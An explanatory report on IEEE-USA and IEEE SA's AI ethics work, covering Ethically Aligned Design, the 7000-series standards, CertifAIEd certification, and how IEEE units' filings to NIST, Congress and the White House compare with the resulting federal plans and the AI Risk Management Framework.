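# IEEE-USA and IEEE's Global AI Ethics and Standards Work

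## What are IEEE-USA, the Global Initiative and the 7000 series, and who speaks for whom?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a worldwide professional society of engineers and technologists. Its unit IEEE-USA represents its US members and takes their views to the US government. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), another unit, develops technical standards for use in any country. In 2016 IEEE SA started a programme on the ethics of AI, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative). Its volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report of principles and recommendations. They also proposed many of the standards now known as the 7000 series, which give engineers procedures for putting such principles into practice.

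IEEE-USA has since recommended this work to Congress and to federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which coordinates federal work on technical standards. The weight of such a recommendation depends on whether it comes from IEEE's American members, its standards body or IEEE as a whole.

### IEEE and its units

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers and the Institute of Radio Engineers merged in 1963 to form IEEE. As IEEE points out, it differs from a trade association because its members are people. An engineer at a chip maker can vote in its elections, but the company cannot. IEEE (2025) reported that membership passed 500,000 for the first time in 2025. A later IEEE count puts it at over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, more than 69 percent of them from outside the United States.

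IEEE-USA speaks for a large minority of IEEE's members. In a letter to a Senate subcommittee, IEEE-USA (2023) put the number of American members at more than 150,000. It has its own Board of Directors, and it writes for Congress, the executive branch, the courts and state and local governments.

IEEE SA answers to a different board, the Board of Governors. The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* states that the association's mission is to serve the global needs of industry, government and the public. IEEE's bylaws list both the Standards Association and IEEE-USA among its "major boards", along with those for education and publications, and neither is a branch of the other.

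The IEEE Board of Directors sits above both, and only it can approve positions on behalf of the global membership. IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026) allows a unit to issue its own policy statements within its geographic, technical or mission scope, as long as they do not conflict with IEEE's global policies. IEEE-USA can therefore take a position on an American AI bill that IEEE as a whole has never considered.

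### How IEEE-USA adopts a position, and what else it sends

A position statement is IEEE-USA's most formal kind of policy text. As IEEE-USA describes the procedure, a committee of US volunteers with expertise in the subject drafts or reviews the statement, sometimes with liaison members from IEEE's technical societies. After the committee approves it, the Vice President of Government Relations and the Government Relations Council review it. It then goes through a communications review, and the IEEE-USA Board of Directors takes the final vote.

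When a statement concerns the work of another IEEE unit, IEEE-USA consults that unit during the review. IEEE-USA gives standards as an example, so it presumably consults IEEE SA before adopting a position on AI standards. The procedure calls only for consultation, and IEEE-USA's board has the deciding vote. Others may quote the adopted statement as the position of IEEE-USA, but may not attribute it to IEEE or to any other unit.

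Letters are harder to attribute, because IEEE-USA's *Public Policy Log* (2024) covers policy communications from both IEEE-USA and other IEEE units. An entry in the log therefore does not prove that IEEE-USA was the author. Of the 15 entries for 2024, several are plainly IEEE-USA's own, such as a July response to the US patent office about AI and prior art. Two others, an April response to the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and September comments on a NIST draft about the misuse of AI models, carry the name IEEE instead. Three more are joint or coalition letters.

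The letterhead is not a reliable guide to which unit is speaking. The USAID response, IEEE-USA (2024), is on IEEE-USA letterhead, but its text offers the views of IEEE and then of IEEE SA. It also describes IEEE as "a globally recognized standards-setting body within IEEE", which fits only IEEE SA. The 2023 letter to the Senate subcommittee presents its comments in IEEE's name, but Ed Palacio, then president of IEEE-USA, signed it. Readers of such letters have to check the letterhead, the name used in the text and the signature separately, because they can point to different units.

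### The Global Initiative and *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE SA launched the Global Initiative in April 2016, at first under the name The IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. According to an early IEEE account, its two jobs were to write *Ethically Aligned Design* and to recommend ideas for new standards.

The first draft came out in December 2016. More than 100 experts wrote its eight sections, which contained over eighty issues and "candidate recommendations", so called because they were still open to debate. IEEE's contents list shows that one section dealt with the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Outside bodies sent over two hundred pages of comment, including the campaign group Privacy International's *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*.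 A second draft followed in December 2017, with five new sections and over 120 issues. It had more than 250 contributors, including new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and drew more than three hundred further pages of comment.

The First Edition of 2019, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, dropped the word "candidate". It rests on eight general principles:

- **Human rights:** systems must respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
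- **Well-being:** their creators should treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success.
- **Data agency:** people should be able to access and securely share their data and keep control of their identity.
- **Effectiveness:** creators and operators should provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose.
- **Transparency:** the basis of any particular decision should always be discoverable.
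- **Accountability:** a system should provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
- **Awareness of misuse:** creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks.
- **Competence:** creators should specify, and operators should have, the knowledge that safe operation needs.

The report groups these under three "pillars": universal human values, political self-determination together with data agency, and technical dependability. Advice in its policy chapter includes regulating for public safety, building expertise inside government and making ethics part of public technology purchasing. The law chapter recommends that governments and industry identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to a machine.

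The First Edition left out three committees' chapters "for timing reasons", according to the report. The chapters covered autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The edition that IEEE units later cited to governments therefore lacks the chapter most relevant to today's arguments about the most capable models.

The Board of Governors of IEEE SA, the standards unit, endorsed the First Edition, but the report is not a position of IEEE as a whole. The board offered it to governments, businesses and the public "for consideration and guidance", and reviewers checked it for consistency with IEEE's existing policy statements. According to a disclaimer at the front, the views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. IEEE-USA's board does not appear in the account of how the document came about.

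The programme continues as the Global Initiative 2.0. Its executive committee agreed on the new form in 2023 and chose a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", as its main task. The report's thesis is that developers should build safety into a system from the outset, under a "Safety First Principle", whereas current governance mostly tries to reduce risks. As of October 2026, IEEE still described the report as future work. It also listed four other activities: a possible further family of standards for generative AI, toolkits for particular industries and governments, a network of "AI Safety Champions", and a campaign to publicise the 7000 series.

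### From a project to a standard

IEEE encouraged members of the Global Initiative to propose standards projects out of their committee work, and by 2019 there were fourteen, numbered P7000 to P7013 ("P" stands for project). The design methods committee inspired P7000, the general principles committee inspired P7001, and the well-being committee inspired P7010. For some others, such as P7003 on bias, the First Edition names no parent committee. Each project is also backed by one of IEEE's technical societies, such as the Computer Society for P7000.

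A project begins when the IEEE SA Standards Board authorises it. A working group then drafts the text. StandICT.eu's *IEEE* explains that any expert can take part in the drafting, but only people who pay for IEEE SA membership or a fee for that ballot can vote. The Standards Board then approves the document and IEEE publishes it. The Board authorised the project for the transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in December 2016 and approved the standard in December 2021, and IEEE published it in March 2022 (IEEE 2022). A standard stays active for up to ten years, and if nobody revises it in that time IEEE moves it to inactive status.

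Not every 7000-series project finishes. P7006, on personal AI agents, and P7013, on facial analysis, do not appear in the list sent to USAID in April 2024. Intertek Inform, a standards catalogue, gives publication dates of June 2024 for the standard on emulated empathy (7014) and July 2024 for the one on fail-safe design (7009). The "P" is an unreliable guide to a standard's status. In April 2026, IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* still printed it before 7002 and 7009, although both had long been published.

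### IEEE 7000: a procedure for finding and building in values

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out the general method of the series. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives the fullest short account of it. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group, so she writes as an insider and an advocate. To illustrate the method's steps, suppose a state agency wants software that screens unemployment benefit claims and flags doubtful ones for a caseworker.

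To describe the software's use, the agency first commits time and money to the exercise and appoints a "Value Lead", who is trained in both ethics and system design and guides the team. The team writes down how and where the software will work. It identifies the people affected, including claimants, caseworkers and the officials who hear appeals, and brings their representatives into the discussion.

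The team and these representatives **elicit values** by working through three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. What good and harm would follow if the system ran at scale (utilitarianism)? How would it change, over time, the character of the people it affects (virtue ethics)? Which principles do the team members think so important that society must keep them (duty ethics)? In the benefits case, they might answer the first question with quick payment and wrongful refusal, and the second with caseworkers who stop using their own judgement. They can add a fourth question that reflects a local philosophical or spiritual tradition. Students using this approach for a Viennese telemedicine start-up identified 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote.

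The team groups the answers around "core values", such as fairness. Each core value has "value qualities" that show what it means in this setting, such as an understandable reason for every flag. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups using seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the chosen priorities.

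The team turns each pairing of a core value and a quality into an "ethical value requirement", specific enough to test where possible, and records it in a Value Register. One might read, "A claimant receives the reason for a flag, in plain language, within two working days." Some requirements need no code, such as hiring more caseworkers if the agency has too few to review the flags.

**Designing against the risks.** For the rest, engineers consider what could defeat the requirement and design system features to address it. For example, if overworked caseworkers might confirm every flag without reading it, the software could require a written reason before any refusal and report how often staff overrule it.

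Spiekermann and Winkler insist that teams should not start from a ready-made list of principles. They describe a student exercise on software that tracks customers' locations in a fashion shop. Students who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical challenge, while those who visited the shop and talked to elderly customers found that "helpfulness" mattered most. One classroom comparison is thin evidence, but the advice would mean not starting even from IEEE's own *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is such a list. Teams using IEEE 7000 consult existing guidelines and laws mainly in the later steps, and may then move a value like privacy back up the ranking.

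The method also lets the team using it set the thresholds. Two agencies could both follow IEEE 7000 and release quite different screening software. A claim of conformity would show how each agency reached its design but would not guarantee that claimants fare well. Researchers have also found the method usable outside the design phase. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied it to a career-counselling chatbot's conversations to identify which values mattered and where the chatbot undermined them.

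### Transparency, bias and well-being

The other three standards each cover a single subject. IEEE 7001 turns transparency, which *Ethically Aligned Design* states as an absolute principle, into a scale. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped to write, which has five groups of beneficiaries: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate score for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and no overall grade. To reach a level, it must demonstrably have a defined property. For bystanders, the first requirement is that a machine identify itself as a machine. Certifiers need at least documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need its source code. Level 1 reflects what well-designed systems already offered, while some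 upper levels required solutions that were still research topics. An agency can use the scale to assess an existing system or to set requirements for one it plans to buy.

IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias. According to IEEE (2025), it includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, and guidance on stating the limits within which an algorithm is valid. Its central element is a "Bias Profile", which IEEE presents as a way to consider bias alongside the development of the system. The early project description said developers would get specific steps for "eliminating issues of negative bias", whereas the published version helps them address bias and distinguishes harmful bias from the "productive" kind that a system needs to make useful predictions. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* describes a seven-year journey, so the project date of September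 2023 in IEEE's catalogue cannot be when the project began.

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, IEEE's term for a document that gives advice, whereas a standard sets requirements. According to IEEE (2020), developers use it to assess a system's impact on well-being throughout the system's life, with indicators from existing, scientifically valid well-being indices. *IEEE 7010* (2020) calls it one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI.

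| Document | Subject | Published | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns in system design | 2021 | On IEEE SA's list of standards |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency | March 2022 | Active |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | January 2025 | Active |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Well-being | May 2020 | Active |

IEEE provides the text of 7001, 7003 and 7010 for free, which removes one obstacle for a public agency that wants to refer to them.

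### CertifAIEd

Standards leave open who checks that anyone has followed them. CertifAIEd is IEEE's certification programme for the ethics of AI systems, and it grew out of a scheme that the Global Initiative inspired. It uses four criteria, which a brochure from IEEE defines:

- **Transparency** concerns the values embedded in a design and openness about the choices behind its development and operation.
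- **Accountability** means that the people and organisations that design a system remain responsible for its outcomes, however autonomous it is.
- **Algorithmic bias** covers the prevention of systematic errors that create unfair outcomes.
- **Privacy** means respect for the private sphere of life.

IEEE divides product certification into four phases. The organisation and IEEE's authorised experts agree on the scope of the assessment, then identify the system's ethical risks and the criteria that apply. Assessors compare the evidence with those criteria, and a system that conforms receives the mark. Individuals who complete training and pass an exam receive a separate certificate. In its 2023 letter to the Senate subcommittee, IEEE said it planned to add criteria on procurement and rights governance, but in 2026 it still presented the programme with the original four criteria. Three of these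 share a subject with a 7000-series standard (7001, 7002 on data privacy, and 7003), but the mark shows conformity with CertifAIEd's own criteria and does not prove that a product meets any of those standards.

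## What did IEEE-USA ask NIST to do with IEEE's ethics standards, and what did NIST do?

Following a 7000-series standard or earning the CertifAIEd mark is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it. NIST is not a regulator and cannot require it, but it writes plans and voluntary guidance for agencies and companies. IEEE's units have sent NIST written advice on AI at least five times since 2019. In 2019, NIST copied two passages from an IEEE-USA letter into a federal plan, which also listed IEEE's standards projects. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework matches several of IEEE's later requests but is not based on IEEE's ethics standards.

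### The 2019 plan for AI standards

A February 2019 executive order called for a NIST plan on how federal agencies should engage with AI standards. NIST published a request for information on 1 May, and IEEE-USA (2019) replied on 28 May with a letter signed by its then president, Thomas Coughlin. The letter opens on behalf of IEEE-USA's members, but the "we" who develop standards later on the first page must be IEEE or its Standards Association.

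About half of the eleven-page letter lists 17 standards projects, with a description of each and the people it concerns. Fourteen are P7000 to P7013, the whole ethics series at the time. The other three cover datasets for medical AI, terminology for AI medical devices, and federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. All 17 were still in development, so NIST had no finished standard to adopt.

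IEEE-USA wanted the government to use its purchasing power to help establish standards for safety, security, transparency and algorithmic bias. It said agencies should favour products that meet "NIST Standards, or other similar standards in industry", and appoint qualified staff to work with bodies such as IEEE SA. It also wanted NIST to engage with groups that already had "mature AI standards initiatives under way", by which it presumably meant IEEE among others. It did not ask NIST to endorse the projects on the list.

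Some of IEEE-USA's advice was closer to ethics. It wanted AI standards to fit "a coherent, well-articulated framework of principles", but it did not name *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose First Edition came out the same year. It asked the government to involve civil rights groups and to give priority to medicine and law. It also wanted NIST to consider standards for the people who operate AI where life, liberty or health is at stake, such as hospital staff who interpret a diagnostic system's results.

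IEEE-USA also asked for annual public evaluations like those of the Text Retrieval Conference, a NIST programme that has tested search technology since 1992. IEEE-USA said results from the programme's legal track had given courts the data they needed to approve AI for finding evidence in lawsuits.

On 2 July, NIST issued a draft plan that listed the same 17 projects as IEEE-USA's letter. The letter was probably not NIST's only source, because some of the 7000-series titles differ from IEEE-USA's wording, most obviously P7013 on facial analysis, and NIST linked to IEEE's web page for the series. The titles of the three projects outside that series match the letter word for word, so NIST most likely took those from IEEE-USA.

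IEEE's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) replied to the draft on 19 July. It names the commenter only as "IEEE" and calls the May letter "the IEEE submission". It lists seven projects that IEEE SA's Standards Board had approved since May. Four concern human augmentation, and the others cover digital services for children, the verification of autonomous systems, and emulated empathy.

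NIST's final plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), came out on 9 August. It included all seven, and NIST corrected the project numbers that IEEE had mistyped. Of the 25 IEEE projects the plan lists, only one, on deep learning and visual experience, is in neither filing. NIST did not take up IEEE's other suggestion, to cite safety standards for aircraft software and cars in a footnote about governance.

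The May letter's clearest influence on the plan is a box headed "Nimble, multi-path standards development", which consists of two passages taken almost word for word from the letter. According to the first, formal standards bodies provide stability, consortia cope with rapid change, open-source projects bring in the wider community, and all of them need to work together better. The second calls for standards processes quick enough for AI and open to "ethically aligned design concepts from the onset". The words "ethically aligned design" are the title of IEEE's ethics report, but they appear in lower case and without any reference to the report.

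NIST's July draft put both passages in quotation marks. Ponikvar (2019), using the same comment template as IEEE, asked NIST to remove the marks and move the credit to a footnote, and NIST did both in the final plan. Readers who skip the footnotes can no longer tell that the words aren't NIST's own. The footnotes credit "IEEE", although IEEE-USA submitted the letter.

NIST was less receptive to the ethics standards themselves. It cited P7000 as its example of a standard on societal and ethical considerations, but in a table of "non-technical standards to inform policy decisions". In its July draft, NIST had called these "additional AI-related standards", while IEEE-USA had presented its projects as technical standards. NIST reported broad agreement that ethics must factor into AI standards, but added that nobody was sure how to do this or whether the scientific and technical basis for it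 existed yet. NIST dropped P7002 altogether. The draft had used it as the example of a privacy standard, but the final plan instead cites documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission.

NIST partly met IEEE-USA's requests on staff and purchasing. It recommended that the government train a "cadre of Federal staff" for standards work and give them a path to promotion. On purchasing, it told agencies to be flexible in choosing AI standards, which is weaker than the preference IEEE-USA wanted. Neither recommendation is good evidence of IEEE-USA's influence, because federal policy already encouraged agencies to use voluntary industry standards and help develop them. NIST also counted comments on the draft from more than 40 organisations, and it deliberately gave no standards body priority over the rest.

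### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. The framework is voluntary and organised around four functions. An organisation sets up policies and responsibilities (govern), identifies the risks of a system in its setting (map), assesses them (measure) and acts on them (manage). NIST issued a request for information in 2021, then published a concept paper and two drafts before releasing the final version in January 2023.

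IEEE SA answered the 2021 request in a reply dated 13 September (IEEE Standards Association, 2021). The reply names one of IEEE SA's public affairs managers and shows no involvement by IEEE-USA. No other filing to NIST relies so heavily on the ethics programme. IEEE SA asked NIST to consult *Ethically Aligned Design*, the 7000 series and the ethics certification programme that preceded CertifAIEd. It drew special attention to IEEE 7010, the recommended practice on well-being, because a system that succeeds by financial measures alone may still do harm.

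IEEE SA also proposed that the framework address human dignity and legal responsibility. It argued that a system can be transparent, fair and accountable and still not deserve trust. Its example was a facial recognition system that uses open algorithms and accurately identifies people of every race, and so gives a small minority vast social control.

NIST did not adopt that view of trust. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should do its intended job reliably without endangering people, withstand attacks and shocks, and protect privacy. The people responsible for it should be open about it, accountable for it, and keep harmful bias under control. Users should be able to understand how it works and what its output means.

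Neither human dignity nor the distribution of power is on the list. IEEE SA had also recommended a governance dimension, and "govern" became one of the four functions. However, NIST had already asked in its request how far the framework should cover governance.

### The joint letter of April 2022

IEEE-USA joined the process when NIST published its first draft. IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 26 April, is a joint filing with IEEE SA. Deborah Cooper, then IEEE-USA's president, signed the cover letter, and each unit contributed its own attachment.

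A single footnote in the cover letter cites *Ethically Aligned Design*, the 7000 series as a whole, IEEE 7000-2021 and IEEE 7010-2020 to support a sentence about the kind of work IEEE SA does. The letter contains no request for NIST to use any of these documents.

In its own comments (Attachment A), IEEE-USA mentions neither *Ethically Aligned Design* nor the 7000 series. It recommends only one standard, IEEE 1012, which covers verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its requirements and does its intended job. The standard assigns systems to "integrity levels". Higher levels call for more intensive checks, including checks by independent assessors, where the public needs protection.

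IEEE SA argued for the ethics standard in Attachment B, where eight of its 28 line-by-line comments refer NIST to IEEE 7000-2021. In several of these, IEEE SA proposed adding terms to the framework's vocabulary, such as "observability" (whether an organisation can see ethical problems in a system) and "controllability" (whether it can do anything about them). In another, it proposed rewriting a passage on system requirements so that teams derive them partly from stakeholders' ethical values, as IEEE 7000 prescribes. The president of IEEE-USA signed the filing, which promoted IEEE 7000, but the detailed argument for the standard came from IEEE SA.

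IEEE-USA first asked NIST to restore the implementation tiers that NIST had mentioned in its concept paper but left out of the first draft. IEEE-USA wanted the strictest risk management for systems that affect human life, well-being and liberty, and a lower level for those that affect substantial opportunities. It offered IEEE 1012 as a model.

The final framework has no section on tiers and does not sort systems into fixed levels. NIST did accept the underlying idea that greater risks need more work, and the framework says risks of serious injury or death call for "the most thorough risk management process". But NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate unless a law or sector rule sets the limit. IEEE-USA's proposal would put a hospital's diagnostic software in a higher tier than a shop's product recommender because of the harm it could do to patients, while under NIST's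 framework the hospital should reach a similar result through its own assessment.

IEEE-USA's second request concerned the draft's diagram of stakeholders, which put developers in the inner circle, buyers and operators in the next, and people subject to an AI system's decisions in the outermost circle with the general public. IEEE-USA objected that someone a system directly affects is not in the same position as someone it may never affect. The final text has a separate entry for "affected individuals/communities", which includes people who never interact with the system themselves. It also lists members of affected communities among those who may take part in design. This met IEEE-USA's request, although NIST still treats affected people mainly as a source of advice to the organisations that build and run AI.

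Seven months before the release of ChatGPT, IEEE-USA also asked for guidance on evaluating general-purpose systems, which it said some people called foundation models. It argued that these systems need their own kind of evaluation because they can perform many tasks and must deal with unpredictable inputs. NIST acknowledged in an appendix that it is hard to predict how large pre-trained models may fail. It also advised organisations to monitor any pre-trained models they build on, and suggested that a later "profile", an application of the framework to a particular use or technology, could cover large language models. The 2023 framework did not itself include the separate evaluation method that IEEE-USA wanted.

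The two attachments contain many smaller requests, with mixed results:

| Request in April 2022 | Made by | Final text of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how and when NIST will review the framework | IEEE SA | Formal review by 2028, with numbered versions and a record of changes |
| Cover environmental risks | IEEE SA | Organisations assess the environmental impact of training and managing models |
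| Deal with a possible conflict with ISO 31000, under which risk can be positive or negative | IEEE SA | Definition adapted from ISO 31000, covering opportunities and threats |
| Add ways for people outside the organisation to seek redress | IEEE SA | Affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes |
| Suggest how to decide whether to deploy a system, possibly with "red lines" | IEEE-USA | Development and deployment should stop while risks are unacceptable |
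| Add controllability and observability to the taxonomy | IEEE SA | Neither is among the seven characteristics |
| Move privacy from the socio-technical characteristics to a section on ethical values | IEEE SA | Privacy is one of seven characteristics, all described as socio-technical |

### How much of this was IEEE's influence?

The 2019 plan is direct proof of IEEE-USA's influence, because NIST reproduced IEEE-USA's words and credited them. The 2023 framework has only similarities to what IEEE-USA requested. In it, NIST acknowledges responses to its request for information, three workshops, and comments on the concept paper and both drafts, but only as a group. After IEEE-USA's April letter, NIST published its *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), took comments until 29 September and held another workshop in October. A change that IEEE-USA requested in April could have come from any of these sources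 or from NIST's own staff.

Most of the successful requests were also general ones that did not depend on IEEE's work. For example, IEEE-USA pointed out that the draft grouped affected people with the general public and had little on the environment. Requests that drew on IEEE's own documents were less successful. NIST did not adopt a structure based on IEEE 1012's integrity levels or add IEEE 7000's controllability and observability to its characteristics. It took its definitions of validation, reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO documents. These choices suggest that IEEE's standards did not strongly shape the framework.

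NIST also heard from a member of an IEEE-USA committee, who spoke at a NIST workshop in 2022, and from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that recommended the same standards. The talk shows that NIST was willing to listen to someone from IEEE-USA, but not that it changed the text as a result. The think tank's support makes it harder to give IEEE-USA sole credit for any change. On the available evidence, IEEE-USA's letter probably added weight to the case for changes that others could also have prompted.

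### Since 2023

IEEE-USA's policy log lists one later filing to NIST on AI, dated 9 September 2024. It responds to NIST AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models. The log attributes the filing to IEEE but doesn't name the unit that wrote it. A search found no filings to NIST from 2025 or 2026, on AI agents or any other topic.

NIST is now revising the framework. It says the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could affect text that matches IEEE's requests. In the 2023 version, experts in diversity, equity and inclusion and members of affected communities appear in the same list of design participants. The item on environmental impact, which IEEE SA would have welcomed, does not use the words "climate change" and may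 remain.

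## How did IEEE-USA cite the ethics work to the White House, Congress and other agencies?

IEEE-USA's letters to bodies other than NIST use the ethics work in three ways. Some mention it to show that IEEE knows the subject. Others recommend a document or the CertifAIEd mark as a tool for officials or companies. A July 2023 letter proposes an unfinished IEEE standard, P3119, as the model for a federal rule. P3119 covers how governments buy AI and is not part of the 7000 series.

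Citing a document as a model for a rule matters more than citing it as a credential. Officials who accept a letter's advice have to adopt some of the model's content, but they can follow all of the advice without opening a document cited as a credential.

### A credential in 2018

In 2018 the federal government was updating its 2016 plan for AI research. IEEE-USA (2018) replied on 26 October to a request for information from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing. The introduction mentions IEEE-USA's 2016 publication on AI policy, then *Ethically Aligned Design* and the technical standards that IEEE was developing. Six numbered recommendations follow, and none cites *Ethically Aligned Design* or the standards.

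The letter doesn't name any individual standard. IEEE-USA footnoted its sentence about the standards, but the footnote links to the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

The recommendations contain one trace of the ethics programme. The first recommendation lists six human rights principles, such as participation and non-discrimination, which IEEE-USA credits to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The list switches from "AI" to "A/IS", the Global Initiative's abbreviation for autonomous and intelligent systems, so IEEE-USA's drafters probably borrowed some wording from the programme without citing it.

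IEEE-USA also missed an obvious chance to cite the 7000 series. It wanted federal research into ways of building ethical principles into autonomous systems, which is close to the subject of the series.

### Certification as a tool of oversight

IEEE-USA sent Congress a letter on 22 May 2023 for the record of a hearing on AI rules, which Senator Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee had held six days earlier. The letter, written on behalf of IEEE, presents CertifAIEd and IEEE 7000 as ways to help oversee AI. It does not mention *Ethically Aligned Design*.

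The letter argues that standards and certification complement regulation. They give companies guidance on how to carry out a law, and they can be adapted to different industries. If countries agree on the same ones, companies also have fewer separate compliance processes. The government could therefore promote ethical practice by encouraging certification. The letter devotes one sentence to IEEE 7000 and does not ask Congress to make standards or certification compulsory.

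The letter doesn't specify which systems should need a certificate, who would supervise the assessors or what should happen to a company that fails, so a senator would have needed more detail to turn it into oversight. It says the CertifAIEd mark demonstrates "an organization's effort" to deliver a more trustworthy system, which is a weaker claim than saying the system is trustworthy. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, so it was recommending its own service.

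### Footnotes to the White House

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, gave IEEE-USA a better opportunity to recommend certification. In April 2023, NTIA asked what measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports that the request contained 34 questions and drew more than 1,440 comments. IEEE-USA replied in June, but a search did not find its letter, so it is unclear whether it recommended CertifAIEd or the 7000 series.

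IEEE-USA's next filing was a letter of 7 July from its president to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was updating the national priorities for AI (Palacio, 2023). It confirms that the earlier letter exists, citing it in six footnotes on subjects that include competition, bias and democracy.

Most of the ethics work cited in this letter is also in the footnotes. Palacio proposed independent audits and certification, and a footnote there cites CertifAIEd and a 2022 IEEE paper on evidence of trustworthiness. The letter also recommends using standards and guidelines against disinformation, unfair algorithms and threats to privacy, and a footnote on the word "standards" cites IEEE SA's whole portfolio of AI standards and projects.

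The letter does not cite *Ethically Aligned Design* or name any 7000-series standard, so officials would have had to search the portfolio for relevant work. For disinformation, the closest match was P7011, an unfinished project on rating the trustworthiness of news sources.

### P3119 as a model for federal purchasing

In the same letter, IEEE-USA made its most specific use of an IEEE standards project. Palacio pointed out that the government had not adapted Part 39 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers federal purchases of information technology, to AI and automated decision systems. He recommended doing so with P3119 as the reference.

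P3119 sets out common definitions and a process that government bodies can follow when they buy such systems. Palacio was most concerned about systems that make "critical decisions", meaning decisions that have legal, material or similarly significant effects on people's lives. His examples include jobs, housing, health care, policing and immigration.

The proposal covers a purchase from start to finish. Suppose a federal agency wants software to screen disability claims.

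**Before the purchase**, the government would revise Part 39 with the help of the public, experts in buying AI, and a team from inside and outside government. The agency would also define the problem. It might find, for instance, that its backlog comes from missing medical records, which screening software would not fix. Palacio suggested that the government use the P3119 draft in a "sandbox", a controlled trial, to test changes to the purchasing rules.

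**During the purchase**, the agency would assess the vendor as well as the product. It would look at how well the company governs its own AI work and treat an unwillingness to attest to this as a risk. The contract would then set specific, measurable terms, with deadlines, for each risk the agency had found. For the disability software, it might limit how many valid claims the system may wrongly flag and give the vendor a month to correct any excess. It would also require continuous monitoring, prompt redress after harmful incidents, and the agency's approval before any new version goes into use.

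After the purchase, the agency would work with the vendor and outside auditors to monitor the data, the model and how people use the system. It would look for misuse, abuse and disuse, such as caseworkers ignoring the software. Independent auditors could check compliance and performance every year under confidentiality agreements.

This is far more useful to an official than a footnote to a portfolio, because it identifies the regulation to change and the terms a contract should contain. But parts of it would be hard to carry out. Approving every new version suits software that changes a few times a year, but IEEE-USA pointed out in a letter to the US Agency for International Development (USAID) nine months later that AI models are "continually updating". Confidential audits would inform the agency, but claimants might never learn what the auditors found.

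P3119 was also still a draft when IEEE-USA asked the government to help test it, and IEEE's members had not yet voted on a final text.

IEEE still listed P3119 as a project in April 2024 and published it in 2025 as IEEE 3119-2025. Over the same period, the White House Office of Management and Budget gave agencies instructions on buying AI in 2024, then replaced them in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-22. The new memorandum tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

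These instructions apply in addition to Part 39 and do not amend it. In 2025, the government separately began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. Neither step is evidence that officials followed IEEE-USA's proposal, since many people outside IEEE also worried about vendors and data.

IEEE-USA (2024) wrote to Senator Gary Peters on 7 May to support his PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. Keith Moore, then IEEE-USA's president, argued that "requiring the use of standards" could reduce or even remove some of the risks of complicated systems. He named no IEEE standard in the letter, although P3119 covered AI purchases of this kind. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

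### Two catalogues in IEEE SA's voice

Two other letters promote the ethics standards at much greater length, mainly on behalf of IEEE SA. IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025) says that IEEE-USA helps other IEEE units with government relations in areas such as standards, which may explain why both letters carry its address. IEEE-USA was probably acting more as a Washington office for IEEE SA than as an author.

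IEEE SA (2023) wrote on 22 September to Senator Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate committee for health, education and labour. Cassidy had published a white paper on AI in those fields. IEEE SA recommended CertifAIEd and described P7003, the bias project, as a possible "roadmap for fair AI development". In the main text, it mentioned *Ethically Aligned Design* mainly for its glossary of AI ethics, and wrongly dated the First Edition to 2018.

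IEEE SA also told Cassidy that it had contributed to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, although the final text did not build on the ethics standards.

The rest of the letter is mostly a list of 16 standards and projects, 10 of them unfinished. The two most relevant to the committee's work are IEEE 7005, which covers how employers handle data about their workers, and P7004, which covers data about children and students. Both appear in numerical order among the others, and the letter doesn't point out their relevance.

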